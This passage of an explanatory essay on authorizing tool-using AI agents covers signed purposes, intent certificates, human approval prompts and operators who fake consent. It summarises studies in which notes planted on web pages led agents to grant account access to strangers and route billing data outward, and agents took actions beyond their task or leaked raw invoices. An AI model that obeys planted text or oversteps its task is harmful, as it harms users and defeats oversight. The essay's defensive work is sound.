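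A human clerk might have believed the same lie, but a complaint that works once on an agent may work on every copy of it, and other customers can reuse the wording. Limits on total refunds per customer and per day therefore matter more for an agent than for a clerk.

### The dispute over signing the purpose

Some researchers want a permission to record its purpose. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a scope such as `files.read` specifies neither the purpose of the task nor the permitted recipients. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) asks how every server can ensure that each call, including details such as the amount and the payee, is a step implied by the user's task.

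Critics reply that a service cannot judge whether an action serves an instruction written in natural language. If the attestation contained the signed instruction "sort out the complaint about order 4711", an €80 refund would serve it only if the complaint were true, and the payments service doesn't know whether it is. The service could ask a language model, but planted text might mislead that model too. South and colleagues' *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes natural-language instructions as an incomplete security tool and proposes converting them into structured permissions.

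The sentence also reveals more about the user, as in Flanagan's example of the flight to a secret job interview. A salted hash hides the text, but then the service can't judge it. The hash mainly helps an auditor, who can later confirm which instruction the supervisor gave if somebody has kept the text.

Checking a hash of the stated intent can also fail. In the first version of the system in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), an attacker could get one action approved and then run a different one. The developers fixed this by checking the exact bytes about to run. A later version accepted reused approvals and blocked only 77.8% of attacks until the developers made each approval single-use.

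Coetzee's hash of the declared action prevents such a swap. But if the misled support agent declares an €80 refund, the hash matches.

Purpose is more useful when it is expressed as limits that a program can check. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, tested this with agents in a signed-in browser. In one scenario, the user asked only for a page summary, but a note planted on the page led the agent to approve a stranger's access to the account. In the other, a note led the agent to register an outside web address to receive billing data. Without a defence, all 73 attacks succeeded. Even with an instruction that only the user's task could authorize such access, 7 of 10 attacks on one model succeeded.

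Hossen then had the service compare each request with a list of what the user's task had authorized, fixed before the agent started. The agents still sent the unauthorized request in all 70 further attacks, and the service refused every one. It accepted the request in all 73 control runs in which the user had asked for it.

This is strong evidence for putting the check at the service, but the tasks were easy to turn into lists of allowed targets because the user either specified the target or authorized none. When the user asked the agent to complete "any pending setup tasks" without giving an address, the list was empty, so the service would have refused even an address the user wanted.

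In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) tried to derive the limits automatically. Their gateway turns the user's request into a short-lived certificate, hides tools the request doesn't need, and compares each proposed call with the certificate. If the user asks for an entry of 23.50, the gateway should reject a call that enters 2,350.

The system completed no unsafe action in its end-to-end trials with real models. It still accepted requests it should have refused at a rate of 9% to 27%, but only as drafts that it did not execute. A stricter version eliminated these errors, but the agents got much less useful work done. Zhu and Wang identify the precision of the certificates as the main remaining problem.

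The critics are therefore right about purposes written as sentences, but a task can still supply better limits than a standing permission, as the supporters argue. Once those limits are precise enough to enforce, they are part of the scope. *Bounded Agents* (2026) treats them this way, letting a purpose narrow a permission but never widen it.

A less revealing option is to describe the agent's job instead of the user's request, as in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026). A service could then question a support agent that asks for payroll data without learning what any customer wrote. None of these methods would stop the €80 refund, because it fits the agent's job, the instruction and the limit.

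### Approving each action

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), users cannot specify every permission before a task starts, so some decisions must be made during the task. A person can make them, but people often approve actions the task does not require.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The study compared three ways of deciding:

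- **Approving every action.** These participants blocked 59.6% of the seven actions.
- **Setting rules in advance.** This group blocked about 20 percentage points less. Most of their rules were "ask", and they then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.
- **Deciding only on actions that a language model had flagged.** The model flagged all seven, and participants still approved 46% of them.

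The third result suggests that a program can compare an action with a task, at least when nobody is trying to fool it. The people were a weaker check, though some may have found the extra actions helpful, since most approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. The study took about 11 minutes on average, so long-term fatigue can't explain the people's results.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) found that people approved fewer unsafe requests when the approval prompt gave them more information. The study collected 960 decisions from 80 volunteers. They approved 55.0% of unsafe requests when the prompt gave a short description of the action, and 32.5% when it gave the exact details, the user's original instruction and a full history. When the prompt also explained what the action would do in combination with earlier steps,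 they approved 24.2%, though this last improvement could be due to chance.

Decisions took longer with the better prompts. The median rose from 16 seconds with the shortest prompt to 33 with the best one. At 33 seconds each, 200 refunds a day would take a supervisor almost two hours, and about a quarter of the unsafe requests would still get through. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, and a supervisor who sees one bad refund in a thousand will probably pay less attention.

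In one example from the study, the user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a report and asks to send it. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file. It detected 89.2% of violations, and for one agent, blocking the actions it flagged cut completed violations from 43.3% to 5.0%. A runtime that keeps such records can catch misuse that a permission check on a single step would allow.

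Outside experiments, many people stop reading approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that did not explain what a command would do. The reports can't show how often approval prevents an accident. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent use automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting works for a long coding job, but a refund that takes a second is complete before the user can stop it.

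NIST warns that agents which ask for approval too often train people to click "allow" without thinking. It compares the problem to attacks in which criminals send login prompts until the victim approves one. Software that learns from these clicks could make this worse. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue, so a runtime should not widen an agent's permission just because a supervisor approved the last fifty refunds.

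Approval is best kept for rare, large or irreversible actions, and the prompt should include information that doesn't come from the agent. For example, a supervisor who sees that a customer has claimed broken goods four times this year might refuse an €80 refund.

### An operator who invents consent

The company that runs the agents can also misuse them. Suppose a travel company's agents book flights for thousands of customers, and its own server signs the attestations that airlines accept. The company could attest that a customer approved a €300 seat upgrade, on which it earns a commission, without asking the customer. It could also turn a customer's approval of one booking into a standing permission for its agents. The airline's checks would pass, and a hardware check of the runtime would show exactly the software the company had installed. Zhu and Wang exclude malicious operators from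 their security claims.

An operator has less power if it does not run the issuer. If customers log in and approve purchases on the airline's own server, the travel company cannot sign for them. But an agent in the customer's logged-in browser can still press the approval button, as in Hossen's test.

A mandate signed with the customer's private key prevents the travel company from inventing consent, as long as the airline requires such a mandate and did not get the customer's public key from the travel company. The company can still ask for a mandate to "manage my travel" that is broad enough to cover the upgrade, or refuse to serve customers who won't sign one. If it stores customers' private keys, it can sign in their name.

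**Audit.** Coetzee requires any party that keeps evidence to log a signed receipt for each decision, including refusals, using hashes and references instead of personal details. The receipts can show which permission the airline accepted, but not whether the customer agreed to it. The airline could therefore report each purchase directly to the customer, who would know. This would catch false consent only after the purchase, and only if the customer reads the message.

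Flanagan suggests that settling liability may be the most compelling reason to identify agents, and asks who is responsible when an agent exceeds its budget. The attestation can help settle part of that question. If an airline accepts a €400 booking under a €300 mandate, the airline's own check failed. If the agent books the wrong flight for €280, the mandate shows that the customer allowed the amount, but whether the customer, the travel company or the software's developer pays depends on contracts and the courts. An operator that might have to pay has a reason to be careful, provided that customers can identify it and it has the money to pay them.

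The payments company can show that it followed the shop's permission when it processed the €80 refund, so the shop will probably bear the loss unless it recovers the money from the customer. If the supervisor also approved the refund on a phone, the record will make the approval look deliberate, even if the prompt was the fortieth that afternoon and the supervisor barely looked at it.
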